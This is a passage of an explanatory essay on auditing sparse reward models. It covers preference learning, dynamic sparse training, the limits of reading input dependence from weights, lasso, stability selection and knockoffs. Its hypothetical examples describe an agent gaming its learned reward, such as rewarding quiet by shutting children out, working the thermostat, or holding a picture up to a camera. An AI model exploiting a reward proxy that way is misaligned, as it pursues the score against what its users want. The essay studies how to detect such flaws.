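# Can sparse weights show what a reward model depends on?

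## Reward models, sparse networks and what an audit has to show

A reward model is a learned function that takes a piece of behaviour, such as a few seconds of a robot's movement or a chatbot's answer, and returns a number. Developers then train a second system to increase that number. They use this method because people can recognise many goals that they can't write down, just as almost anyone can pick the better of two attempts at scrambled eggs without having a formula for it. However, the second system learns to produce whatever scores highly, including things nobody meant to reward. Anyone who wants to check a reward model before using it therefore has to find out which features of the behaviour the score depends on.

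It is hard to tell what an ordinary neural network depends on, because every input connects to every unit in the first layer, and each of those connects to every unit in the next, so the output can depend on any mix of the inputs. In a sparse network, most connections are exactly zero. If each input has only a few connections, and some have none, an auditor may be able to tell what the model depends on by looking at the connections that remain. How well this works is partly a question for experiments and partly a question of what "depends on" means, which is easier to explain after describing how the models work.

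### From choices to scores

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the modern pattern for preference-based reinforcement learning. A person watches two one- or two-second clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network learns a reward function from these choices, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent on that function, and the agent's new behaviour supplies the next clips. Contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

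The step from choices to scores uses a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Call the two clips, or segments, $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$. Each is a sequence of states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$, and the reward model gives every step a score $\hat r(s_t, a_t)$. The predicted probability that the person prefers $\sigma^1$ is

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^0, a_t^0) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1)}.$$

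Dividing top and bottom by the numerator turns this into $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is the total score of $\sigma^1$ minus the total score of $\sigma^0$. When $\Delta$ is 0, the predicted probability that $\sigma^1$ is preferred is 50%, and when $\Delta$ is 2, it is about 88%. Chess similarly uses the gap between two players' Elo ratings to predict who wins.

Training adjusts the network's weights to minimise the cross-entropy between these predictions and the recorded choices:

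$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(\sigma^0,\sigma^1,y)\sim D}\big[\,y \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) + (1-y)\log P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1)\,\big].$$

Here $D$ is the set of comparisons, and the label $y$ is 1 if the person chose $\sigma^1$, 0 if they chose $\sigma^0$, and 0.5 for a tie. With a gap of 2 in favour of $\sigma^1$, the loss is about 0.13 if the person chose $\sigma^1$ and 2.13 if they chose $\sigma^0$, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most.

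Predictions depend only on $\Delta$, the difference between the two clips' total scores. Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction when the clips are equally long, which is why Christiano and colleagues had to fix the average reward at zero by hand. This matters for audits because training on comparisons can't make a model ignore something that never differs between the options. Suppose the score includes a weight times the room temperature, and both clips in every pair come from the same afternoon. The term adds the same amount to both totals and drops out of $\Delta$. The loss then has no slope with respect to that weight, so the weight keeps its random starting value.

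### Named variables and tokens

Research on sparsity uses two very different kinds of reward model. One is a small network that takes a list of state variables. In *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity*, Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues (2025) used four hidden layers of 128 units each, and in one of their tasks 17 numbers describe the state of a simulated running cheetah. Each number enters the network only through its own column of 128 weights in the first weight matrix, so if all 128 are zero, that number cannot affect the score.

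The other kind scores text. Developers take a pretrained language model, remove the part that predicts the next word, and attach a "scalar head", a single linear layer that outputs one number. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) the score for a prompt $q$ and response $y$ takes the form

$$r(q, y) = W^\top \mathbf{h}_{\text{last}}(q \oplus y) + b,$$

where $\mathbf{h}_{\text{last}}$ is the model's internal state at the last token of the combined text (a token is a word or word fragment). The loss is the same as for clips, with one score per response in place of a sum over steps. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it in full and treats this architecture as the default. The cancellation carries over as well: any part of the score that comes from the prompt alone disappears when two answers to the same prompt compete.

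Scores at earlier tokens don't help much in working out which words led to the reward. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained standard reward models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Their scores at the final token identified the better response 84% to 94% of the time. Their scores halfway through the response did so only 48% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

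For an auditor, the more basic difference is what counts as an input. A small network that serves as a robot's reward model may have an input column for "distance to the wall", so it is clear what reading dependencies off the input connections would mean. A text reward model takes tokens as inputs and processes them with the same weights at every position. Flattery, length and factual accuracy exist only as patterns across many tokens, so an auditor first has to find the features inside the model.

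### Masks, and how a network gets one

*Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021), a survey of more than 300 papers, distinguishes sparsity of the model from "ephemeral" sparsity, which changes with each example. Weight sparsity is the first kind. Most connections are zero, and the same ones are zero for every input. Activation sparsity is the second kind. Most internal units are inactive on a given input, but different units are active for different inputs. A network can have high activation sparsity with no missing connections, in which case its wiring doesn't rule out any dependencies. Some models have both kinds of sparsity. In the sparsest of the transformers in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), about 1 in 1,000 weights and about 1 in 4 activations are nonzero.

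A mask is a grid of zeros and ones, the same shape as the weight matrix, that records which connections exist. The network multiplies the mask and the weight matrix entry by entry and computes with the result. Removing one connection sets one entry of the mask to zero, and removing an input sets its whole column to zero.

The obvious way to get a mask is to train a dense network and prune it. Static sparse training instead draws a random mask at the start and never changes it. Dynamic sparse training also starts from a random mask but revises it along the way:

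1. Draw a random mask at the chosen sparsity, say 80% zeros.
2. Train the surviving weights for a while in the usual way.
3. Drop a fraction of the connections, namely those whose weights are closest to zero.
4. Grow the same number of connections in empty places, and go back to step 2.

The number of connections stays fixed while their positions gradually move to where they are useful. The two standard versions differ mainly in step 4. Mocanu, Mocanu and colleagues (2017) introduced Sparse Evolutionary Training (SET), which adds the new connections at random, in *Scalable Training of Artificial Neural Networks with Adaptive Sparse Connectivity*. In their experiments, they replaced 30% of the connections after each pass through the data, but added no new ones after the last removal.

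*Rigging the Lottery* (Evci, Gale and colleagues, 2019) introduced RigL, which uses gradients to choose which connections to add. At each update, it computes the gradient of the loss for the absent connections too, and adds those with the largest gradients, because weights there would reduce the loss fastest. New weights start at zero, so adding them doesn't change the output. By default, RigL updates the mask every 100 training steps. It replaces 30% of the connections at first, reduces that share along a cosine curve, and stops about three quarters of the way through training. On the ImageNet image-recognition benchmark, with 90% of the weights missing, a static random mask reached 65.8% accuracy, SET 69.6% and RigL 72.0%, compared with 76.8% for the dense network.

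These details matter to anyone using the mask as evidence. A connection in a SET network may be there because it proved useful, or because it was added at random one pass ago. Under RigL it may be there because a single batch of data produced a large gradient. In the simplest RigL setting, with equal sparsity in every layer, Evci and colleagues leave the first layer dense because making it sparse hurts performance disproportionately, but that is the layer the auditor wants to read. R2N, the method of Muslimani and colleagues, instead applies RigL only to the reward model's input layer.

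The idea that a network's connections might show which inputs matter goes back to SET itself. Mocanu and colleagues trained a SET network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and counted the connections at each pixel. Pixels in the middle, where the digits are, ended up with many connections, while those at the edges had few or none. They suggested using this pattern to find the most important features in large datasets. However, the network was a restricted Boltzmann machine, which learns to model the images rather than classify them. Its connections tracked where the ink is, which may not be what a classifier uses. *A Brain-inspired Algorithm for Training Highly Sparse Neural Networks* (2019) applied the claim to classification, stating that the evolved connections of the inputs "reflect very well their impact on the classification task". The proposal for reward models extends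 the claim again, from predicting class labels to predicting what a person preferred.

### Three meanings of "depends on"

Muslimani and colleagues motivate their work with a household robot that learns to clean a toy room from human preferences, while its sensors also pick up children's voices, the colours of the toys and the temperature. A made-up version of that robot shows how an auditor can ask one question and get three different answers. Suppose it has four inputs: the number of toys on the floor, the loudness of the room on a ten-point scale, the temperature in degrees Celsius, and a flag that switches from 0 to 1 when a child is within reach of its arm. After sparse training, the score at each moment is

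$$\hat r = -2 \cdot \text{toys} \;-\; 0.5 \cdot \text{loudness} \;+\; 3\cdot\max(0,\ \text{temperature} - 35).$$

The toys term is what the family wanted. Loudness is included because children make noise while the toys are out, so the tidy clips were also the quiet ones. The temperature term comes from a hidden unit that stays inactive below 35 degrees. No clip was recorded at a temperature that high, so training never changed the unit's weights, which happened to start out large enough to survive pruning. The child flag is missing because no clip showed a child near the arm. The flag was therefore always 0 and its weights got no gradient, so pruning removed them and RigL had no gradient with which to restore them.

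| Input | Does a path of nonzero weights lead to the score? | Does changing it change the score, between 15 and 30 °C? | Does it matter to the family? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toys on the floor | yes | yes | yes |
| Loudness | yes | yes | no |
| Temperature | yes | no | no |
| Child within reach | no | no | yes |

The columns are structural dependence, functional dependence and relevance. A mask, together with the weights, settles the structural column and nothing else.

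A structural "no" is worth having. With no path, no change to the child flag can move the score, in any room at any temperature, and the auditor can stop testing that input for as long as the weights stay as they are. A structural "yes" only puts the input on a list of suspects, and at moderate sparsity the list can be long. In a first layer of 128 units, a random mask with 80% zeros leaves a given input entirely unconnected with probability $0.8^{128}$, less than one in a trillion. Whatever disconnects an input has to happen during training. At the other extreme wires go missing for bad reasons: Pasande, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *When Sparsity Breaks Connectivity*, report that at 99% sparsity and above, dynamic sparse training tends to destroy the pathways between inputs and outputs, and performance drops sharply. (They call one of their measures "functional reachability", but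 it describes the graph of connections, so it belongs in the structural column.)

Showing functional dependence requires an experiment. The auditor changes the loudness, holds everything else fixed and watches the score. In this example, a drop of four points on the loudness scale raises the score as much as picking up one toy, so a robot trained on the score would be rewarded for shutting the children out of the room. The auditor can then ask for new comparisons that break the link between quiet and tidiness, such as a noisy tidy room against a quiet messy one, and retrain the model. The finding should state the range it covers, because temperature has no effect on the score between 15 and 30 degrees, but at 36 it changes the score by as much as one and a half toys.

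Relevance comes from the family, or whoever specifies the task, rather than from the network, and the auditor needs it to compare with the other two columns. The most serious fault in the table is that the child flag doesn't affect the score when it should, and testing only the inputs that do affect the score would not reveal this. A sparse mask could be especially useful here, because an empty column next to "child within reach" is easy to spot, provided someone has written down beforehand that the column should not be empty.

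### Convincing and faithful explanations

Suppose a tool gives the auditor a ranked list of inputs with "toys on the floor" at the top. The list looks right, but that is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it seems. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People do better with this system because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. In the real world, they worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false explanation.

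Written explanations carry the same risk. Some newer reward models write a critique of two answers before choosing the better one, but training commonly rewards them only for choosing correctly. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) documents inconsistencies between the verdicts and the reasoning before them.

This confusion is particularly damaging with reward models, because the auditor is mostly looking for models that respond to the wrong things, and a faithful explanation of such a model looks wrong. In the robot example, loudness is a poor reason to prefer one cleaning job to another. An auditor who grades explanations by whether they name sensible features will therefore prefer a false list containing only the toys, and miss the dependence on loudness that the audit was meant to find. Jacovi and Goldberg's rule is to keep human judgement of an explanation's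 quality, and human labels of the right answer, out of any test of faithfulness. In the robot example, this means that a feature's relevance must not affect the measurement of functional dependence.

They also don't accept the label "inherently interpretable" without evidence. Researchers once treated attention weights, which set how much a language model draws on each earlier token, as a built-in explanation, until several studies cast doubt on them. Sparse connections are part of the model, so it is true of the robot that temperature has a path to the score. But it doesn't follow that temperature matters, or that it matters more than loudness because more connections leave it. One common check is erasure, which removes the inputs an explanation ranks highest to see whether the output changes, then removes the lowest to see whether it stays the same. A ranking with temperature at the top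 would fail that check in any room at 20 degrees.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation is faithful everywhere, and argue for assessing degrees of faithfulness on particular tasks or regions of input. That seems right, but for a reward model the relevant region changes during training as the agent seeks higher scores. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons as the agent learned kept it from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. An erasure test that covers only the original clips would make the temperature input look harmless, even though the robot might later learn to raise its score by adjusting the thermostat.

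## What theory says about reading inputs from connections

A short proof shows that an input with no path of nonzero weights to the score, such as the robot's child flag, cannot affect the score. Most other conclusions an auditor might want to draw from the connections are false in general, as small counterexamples show.

### The no-path guarantee

Suppose layer $l$ of a network computes $h^l = a(W^l h^{l-1} + b^l)$, where $h^0$ is the list of inputs, $W^l$ holds the weights, $b^l$ holds the constant offsets, and the activation function $a$ acts on each unit separately. If we mark an input $x_j$ and every unit that a path of nonzero weights from $x_j$ reaches, then changing $x_j$ while holding the other inputs fixed leaves every unmarked unit unchanged.

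The proof goes layer by layer. The only input that changes is $x_j$, which is marked. Suppose no unmarked unit in layer $l-1$ changes. Every weight from a marked unit in that layer to an unmarked unit in layer $l$ must be zero, since a nonzero weight would extend the path and mark the second unit too. The marked units therefore contribute zero to the unmarked unit's sum whatever their values, and the unmarked units contribute what they did before, so its sum and output stay the same. Repeating this step up to the last layer shows that changing $x_j$ cannot change an unmarked score.

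An auditor can check which inputs have a path to the score by multiplying the masks of the successive layers together. The entry for $x_j$ in the product is the number of paths from $x_j$ to the score, and a zero guarantees that the score does not depend on $x_j$. An empty column for $x_j$ in the first layer's mask is enough to produce a zero, but the entry is also zero if $x_j$ connects only to hidden units that have no path to the score.

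The guarantee requires exact zeros and a graph that includes everything the program computes. For example, a normalisation step that divides each unit by the average of its layer links all of those units, and a preprocessing step that calculates speed from position gives position a path through speed. The guarantee also assumes that the other inputs are held fixed, so it doesn't cover relationships between inputs outside the network. Opening a window changes the temperature and may also let in noise, so the score can change with temperature through the loudness sensor even if temperature's own column is empty.

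A similar result holds for weights that are small rather than zero. Many networks use the ReLU activation, $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, whose output never changes by more than $z$ does. A shift of $\delta$ in $x_j$ therefore moves the score by at most $|\delta|$ times the sum, over all paths from $x_j$ to the score, of the product of the absolute weights along each path. If this sum is tiny, the auditor can dismiss the input for practical purposes, but an input with a large sum may still have no effect.

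### Strong connections with no effect

Consider a reward model with two inputs and three hidden units:

$$r = 50\,\text{ReLU}(0.1\,x_1) + \text{ReLU}(3\,x_2) - \text{ReLU}(3\,x_2).$$

The two $x_2$ terms cancel, so for positive inputs the score is simply $5x_1$. There are three obvious ways to read the first layer. An auditor can ask whether an input has a connection at all, count its connections, or add up their sizes. Atashgahi, Sokar and colleagues (2020), in *Quick and Robust Feature Selection*, proposed the last of these under the name neuron strength:

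$$s_j = \sum_i \left|W^1_{ij}\right|,$$

where the sum runs over the units of the first hidden layer.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Path to the score | yes | yes |
| Number of connections | 1 | 2 |
| Neuron strength | 0.1 | 6 |
| Slope of the score, for positive inputs | 5 | 0 |

The count and the strength both put $x_2$ first, and $x_2$ has no effect whatever.

A trained network probably contains no two hidden units that cancel exactly, but near-cancellation is almost as misleading. For example, $\text{ReLU}(3x_2) - \text{ReLU}(2.9x_2)$ has a strength of 5.9 and a slope of 0.1. The $x_1$ half of the example doesn't require any cancellation, because neuron strength depends on how the network divides a slope between its layers. For any positive $c$, $\text{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\text{ReLU}(z)$, so $50\,\text{ReLU}(0.1x_1)$, $5\,\text{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $0.05\,\text{ReLU}(100x_1)$ are the same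 function but have strengths of 0.1, 1 and 100.

Weight decay, a common training penalty on squared weights, makes the division less arbitrary. For a slope of 5 through one unit, the penalty is smallest when the weight on each side is $\sqrt5 \approx 2.2$. Balancing the $x_2$ units in the same way gives each a first-layer weight of about 1.7, or 3.5 in total, so $x_2$ still ranks first. With enough training, the penalty would also shrink the useless pair's weights toward zero, which is a reason to expect strength to work better in practice than in the worst case.

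Two details of the original method matter for audits. Atashgahi, Sokar and colleagues trained a sparse network to rebuild its inputs from noisy copies, without labels, so a strong input in their setting is one that helps reconstruct the data. They also drew each new connection's weight from a standard normal distribution, whose average absolute value is about 0.8. A connection just added to a noise feature would therefore contribute, on average, eight times the strength of $x_1$ above.

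Gradients are the natural alternative. *Unveiling the Power of Sparse Neural Networks for Feature Selection* (Atashgahi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) takes the gradient of each output with respect to each input, averages its absolute value over the data, and ranks inputs by the result. On positive data, this correctly gives 5 and 0 in the example. But the experiments summed both measures over the whole of training, because this improved the selection. That makes sense for choosing features, but in an audit it mixes the finished model with earlier versions that nobody will use.

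An auditor cannot always tell whether an input matters by multiplying the weights through all the layers, even with signs included. The method works in the example, where it gives $0.1 \times 50 = 5$ for $x_1$ and $3 \times 1 + 3 \times (-1) = 0$ for $x_2$. But for $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, the signed products are 1 and −1, which also add up to 0, although the slope of $|x|$ is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. Signed products therefore give zero both for an input that does nothing and for one that nearly always matters, and absolute products give a positive number for both. To tell the two cases apart, the auditor has to run the model and see which units are active on which inputs.

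### The choice of units

Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 to the score for each metre between the robot and the wall. If the sensor reports millimetres instead, a weight of 0.0005 gives the same predictions. But magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights first, so it may remove the distance input from the millimetre version and not from the metre version.

RigL adds connections with large gradients and prunes those with small weights, so an input's unit of measurement affects both steps, in opposite directions. The gradient for a first-layer weight is the error signal at the hidden neuron multiplied by the input's value. Changing an input from metres to millimetres makes that gradient a thousand times larger, so RigL readily adds the connection. But the connection then needs a weight a thousand times smaller, so the next round of pruning readily removes it.

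The usual remedy is to divide each input by its standard deviation in the training data, so that its weight measures the effect of a typical variation. The weights can then be compared fairly if the auditor cares about the conditions in the training data, but an auditor of a reward model often cares about other conditions. If the room stayed within a degree of 20 in every clip, one standard deviation of temperature is a fraction of a degree, and a robot that learns to work the thermostat will change the temperature by dozens of standard deviations. The child flag was 0 in every clip, so its standard deviation is zero and it can't be standardised.

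### A missing input can leave its information behind

Let $x_1$ be the true number of toys in the toy box and let $x_2 = x_1 + \varepsilon$ be a camera's estimate of it, both scaled so that $x_1$ has variance 1. The camera's error $\varepsilon$ is independent of $x_1$ and has variance 0.1. People care only about $x_1$, but sparse training removes it and keeps $x_2$, perhaps because the model received $x_1$ in units that required a small weight.

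The best linear predictor of $x_1$ is $x_2/1.1$, which accounts for $1/1.1$, or 91%, of its variance. A reward model that returns this value loses very little accuracy, so its test results would look normal. The empty column next to $x_1$ is correct, because adding a toy to the box leaves the score unchanged when the camera's estimate is held fixed, but the score still has a correlation of 0.95 with $x_1$.

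So an empty column is little evidence that a score carries no information about something, such as a person's sex or race, because the other columns may hold a good substitute. Reward models have a further problem. The camera's error was random and harmless on the recorded clips, but an agent that trains on the score can make the error as large as it likes, for instance by holding a picture of a full toy box up to the lens. The auditor should read this mask as a warning, because it omits the input that people care about and uses a proxy instead.

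### Weights that comparisons leave open

The room-temperature example showed that comparisons can't settle the weight of a feature that never differs between the two clips. A linear score makes it possible to see what else they leave open. Let $\hat r = w \cdot \phi$, where $\phi$ lists the features at each step. Add up the features over each segment and let $d$ be the total for $\sigma^1$ minus the total for $\sigma^0$. Then $\Delta = w \cdot d$, and the slope of the loss with respect to a single weight is

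$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = \mathbb{E}\big[(P - y)\, d_k\big],$$

where $P$ is short for $P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0)$. If feature $k$ has the same total in both segments of every pair, $d_k$ is always zero and so is the slope, and weights of 0, 3 and −40 fit the choices equally well.

*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) explains this geometrically. If people answer without error, each answer gives the sign of $w \cdot d$, which cuts away half of the possible weight vectors. Further answers shrink the remaining set. If $d_k = 0$ in every comparison, every cut runs parallel to the $w_k$ axis, so no number of cuts can limit $w_k$.

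The choices can also leave combinations of weights undetermined. If toys and loudness always differ by the same amount between the two clips, the choices determine the sum of their weights but not how to divide it. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) states this more generally. Its bound on the estimation error depends on the curvature of the loss, and both hold only in a measure of distance built from the data. If two weight vectors differ only in a direction along which no compared pair differs, the distance between them in that measure is zero, however much the weights themselves differ.

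Whether the mask keeps such a weight depends on the training recipe. With weight decay, the weight shrinks towards zero and pruning removes it. Without weight decay, it may remain, as the robot's temperature weights did. SET may also restore a dropped connection by chance. Neither a connection nor a gap would therefore give an auditor evidence about anyone's preferences.

In a nonlinear model, however, the temperature weight can affect $\Delta$ even when the two clips are equally warm. For example, a hidden unit that takes both temperature and toys as inputs may be active in the messy clip and inactive in the tidy one. Training will then adjust the temperature weight, but only for its part in that interaction. The comparison still provides no evidence about whether people prefer a warmer room.

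For chatbots, *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats the answers to a prompt as points and each comparison as a line between two of them. It shows that the differences between compared answers determine the rewards only up to a constant within each connected group. The comparisons therefore can't show how much the reward depends on a property that every answer in a group shares. For example, if all the answers to French questions are in French, the comparisons don't determine how much the score should depend on the language. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that even the full pattern of noisy choices between possible trajectories doesn't determine the reward for transitions that can never occur, and determines the rest only up to certain terms that cancel along a trajectory.

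The direct remedy is to collect pairs of answers that differ in the feature. Another is to also collect judgements of single answers. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds the probability that an answer exceeds each of two fixed thresholds, and proves that this determines both the average reward and its spread wherever there are data.

Features that do differ pose a harder problem, because people may not notice the differences. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models people who notice some differences and fall back on defaults for the rest. For any candidate reward and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choice probabilities exactly, so a bigger model or more of the same labels won't tell the candidates apart. A zero weight on the child flag might mean that the family doesn't mind where the arm is, or equally that someone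 watching a two-second clip was looking at the toys.

### What the lasso needs in order to find the right inputs

Statisticians have a large literature on recovering the inputs that an outcome depends on, and it shows how much has to hold before a sparse model can be trusted on this point. The best-understood method is the lasso, which fits a linear model by minimising

$$\lVert Y - X\beta \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_k |\beta_k|.$$

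The penalty sets some coefficients to exactly zero. If $Y$ is a linear function of a few inputs plus noise, we hope that, with enough data, the nonzero coefficients will belong to those inputs.

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, found that one condition almost completely decides the matter. Let $C_{11}$ hold the covariances among the relevant inputs and $C_{21}$ those between the irrelevant and the relevant ones. The irrepresentable condition is

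$$\left| C_{21} C_{11}^{-1}\, \text{sign}(\beta_1) \right| < 1$$

for every irrelevant input, where $\beta_1$ holds the true nonzero coefficients. In words: predict the irrelevant input from the relevant ones by linear regression, flip the sign of each coefficient whose input has a negative effect on $Y$, and add them up. If the total stays clear of 1 in absolute value, the probability that the lasso finds the right inputs with the right signs approaches 1 as the data grow, for a suitable $\lambda$. If the total exceeds 1, it doesn't, for any $\lambda$.

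Zhao and Yu's smallest example has two independent, relevant inputs and a third, irrelevant input that combines them with independent noise $e$: $x_3 = \frac23 x_1 + \frac23 x_2 + \frac13 e$. When the true effects are 2 and 3, the total is $\frac23 + \frac23 = \frac43$, and the condition fails. In a run with 1,000 samples, the lasso selected $x_3$ before either relevant input and never removed it, however weak the penalty became. When the effects are −2 and 3, the total is $-\frac23 + \frac23 = 0$, and the lasso correctly drops $x_3$. The correlations among the inputs are the same in both cases. Zhao and Yu attribute the failure to the penalty, which shrinks the coefficients of the relevant inputs too much, so that an irrelevant input correlated with them can make up the difference.

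The toy-box example is the easy case because it has only one relevant input. With both inputs standardised, the total is their correlation, 0.95, so the lasso would eventually keep the true count and drop the camera. But if a change of units doubles the camera's numbers relative to the original scale, the total is 2 and the condition fails, because a smaller coefficient on the camera now gives nearly the same predictions.

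Zhao and Yu tested how often the condition holds by drawing random covariance matrices. With 16 inputs, about as many as the cheetah's 17, it held in 94% of draws when two inputs were relevant, 45% when four were, and 9% when eight were. With 256 inputs, a quarter of them relevant, it never held in 1,000 draws. These figures are a rough guide because a real robot's correlations are not random draws, but joint angles and velocities that move together are not a favourable case.

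Plain magnitude pruning does better here. Zhao and Yu note that, for a fixed number of inputs, one can fit an ordinary dense regression and delete every coefficient below a threshold that shrinks slowly as the data grow. This finds the right inputs whether or not the irrepresentable condition holds, as long as no input is an exact combination of the others. It works because each coefficient in a linear model is the slope of the output with respect to its input. The result doesn't apply to first-layer weights in a deep network, which are not slopes.

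All of these theorems are about the data, and describe when a procedure recovers the inputs that generated $Y$. No theorem is needed to tell what the fitted linear model itself depends on. Each coefficient is the exact size of the model's dependence on that input, so a coefficient of zero means no dependence. This holds even for an input like $x_3$, which did not help generate $Y$.

### Repeating the selection

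If a single sparse fit is unreliable, one can run many and see which inputs keep coming back. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, draw a random half of the data, run a selection method such as the lasso, note which inputs it picks, and repeat about 100 times. They keep the inputs that appear in at least a fraction $\pi$ of the runs, typically between 0.6 and 0.9. If $V$ is the number of irrelevant inputs that get through, $p$ the number of inputs and $q$ the average number that a run selects, then

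$$\mathbb{E}(V) \le \frac{1}{2\pi - 1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p}.$$

With 1,000 inputs, five selections per run and $\pi = 0.9$, the bound is 0.03 false selections. With the cheetah's 17 inputs it is 1.8, a weak guarantee when only about five inputs are involved. The method was developed for problems with many inputs, as in genetics, where its guarantee is strongest.

The bound also assumes that the selection method does no worse than guessing, which is a mild assumption, and that the irrelevant inputs are exchangeable. In practice, according to *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014), exchangeability means that each irrelevant input has the same chance of selection. A proxy feature breaks this assumption because a method will select a noisy copy of a relevant input far more often than pure noise. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) introduced a variant that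 draws the halves in complementary pairs, and *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022) credits this line of work with bounds that need neither assumption. However, any version that keeps the inputs selected most consistently will still keep a proxy that is selected in every run.

A second technique, the randomised lasso, does help against proxies. It multiplies each input's penalty by a random factor in every run. An irrelevant input is selected only when the irrepresentable condition fails for it. With random penalties, the condition fails in some runs and holds in others, so the input is selected less often. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that, for large enough $\lambda$, the randomised lasso with high probability selects no irrelevant input and keeps every input with a sufficiently large effect. Their proof requires a condition on the correlations that is typically much weaker than the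 irrepresentable condition.

They tried both on 115 samples of a bacterium's gene activity, with vitamin production as the outcome. They shuffled all but six of the 4,088 genes across samples, which broke any link between those genes and the outcome. The ordinary lasso, tuned by cross-validation, selected 14 shuffled genes. With repeated halves of the data, at least four of the six unshuffled genes stood out, and with random penalties all six ranked above every shuffled one.

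Stability selection does not require the lasso. A developer could retrain a sparse reward model on random halves of the comparisons and count how often the model keeps each input. The counts would describe the data and the training procedure, and they could mislead someone auditing a particular model. If only 30% of the runs keep loudness, for example, stability selection discards it as unstable, but a deployed model from one of those runs still depends on loudness.

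### Knockoffs and the difference between data and model

Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, start from a definition that fits any kind of relationship, linear or not. An input is null if, once the other inputs are known, it gives no further information about the outcome. Their method gives every input a fake twin, its knockoff, and uses the twins to estimate how many false discoveries are getting through:

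1. Generate knockoffs without looking at the outcome, such that swapping any set of inputs with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution unchanged.
2. Fit any model to the inputs and knockoffs together, and compute an importance for each.
3. Let $W_j$ be the importance of input $j$ minus that of its knockoff. For a null input the sign of $W_j$ is a fair coin flip, so large negative values are about as common as large positive ones.
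4. Choose the smallest threshold $t$ at which one plus the number of inputs with $W_j \le -t$, divided by the number with $W_j \ge t$, is at most a target $q$. Keep the inputs with $W_j \ge t$.

The expected proportion of nulls among the selected inputs is at most $q$. This holds for any sample size and any relationship between inputs and outcome, but it requires knowing the joint distribution of the inputs. That requirement may be manageable for a simulated robot, because the developer can easily generate unlabelled clips and use them to estimate the distribution. It is harder to meet once the agent starts to learn, since changes in its behaviour keep changing the distribution.

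Small models face a different limit. Because of the "one plus" in the last step, the procedure must keep at least $1/q$ inputs or none. At a target of 10%, that is ten of the cheetah's 17 inputs. Candès and colleagues offer a slower test for such cases, which repeatedly redraws one input from its distribution given the others, refits the model, and counts how often the redrawn input's importance matches the real one's. With 99 refits per input, a 17-input model needs 1,683 refits, which is tedious but possible for a small network.

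In an example from the same paper, a variable has a nonzero coefficient but is still null. Let $x_1$ be a standard normal variable and let $x_2$ be 1 when $x_1$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The outcome follows a logistic model that depends on $x_1 + x_2$. The coefficient of $x_2$ is 1, but $x_2$ is null because $x_1$ determines it. Candès and colleagues are content to leave $x_2$ out, since they want to find the informative variables. An auditor can't leave it out, because if a reward model has that coefficient and the agent finds a way to switch $x_2$ on without changing $x_1$, the score goes up by 1. The paper also mentions a case in which $x_3$ is exactly $x_1 - x_2$. Any two of the three variables then determine the third, so all three are null, even though the outcome depends on them.

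Knockoffs work with any importance measure, including ones computed from the weights of a network. A poor measure doesn't raise the error rate, but it lowers power, the share of relevant inputs that the method finds. In *DeepPINK*, Lu, Fan and colleagues (2018) found that feeding inputs and knockoffs into an ordinary network kept false discoveries under control but often found almost none of the relevant inputs. They added a first layer that combines each input only with its own knockoff, with equal starting weights, so that training has to favour one over the other. They compute an input's importance by multiplying its weight in this layer by the signed product of the weights through all the later layers, whereas neuron strength uses the sum of first-layer weights.

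In simulations with 1,000 samples and a target of 20%, their network found nearly all the relevant inputs. With 1,000 inputs, 10 of them relevant, and an outcome that followed the cube of a weighted sum, its power was 100%, against 16% for the ordinary network. But that function always rises or always falls in each input, as does the linear one in their other test, and signed products suit such functions. For a reward that peaks at a target speed and falls on either side, the products could cancel as they do for $|x|$, and the method might then miss the input. Its knockoffs also assume normally distributed inputs, which strictly rules out an on-off flag. *GRIP2* (2026), a later paper on neural knockoffs, uses DeepPINK as a baseline and also measures how much the selected sets overlap between runs with different noise and starting weights.

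### How much a good model has to rely on an input

Selection gives a yes or no for each input. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, point out that a place in a sparse model doesn't show how heavily the model relies on an input, and they measure that directly. The reliance of a model $f$ on an input is

$$MR(f) = \frac{\text{expected loss of } f \text{ with that input scrambled}}{\text{expected loss of } f},$$

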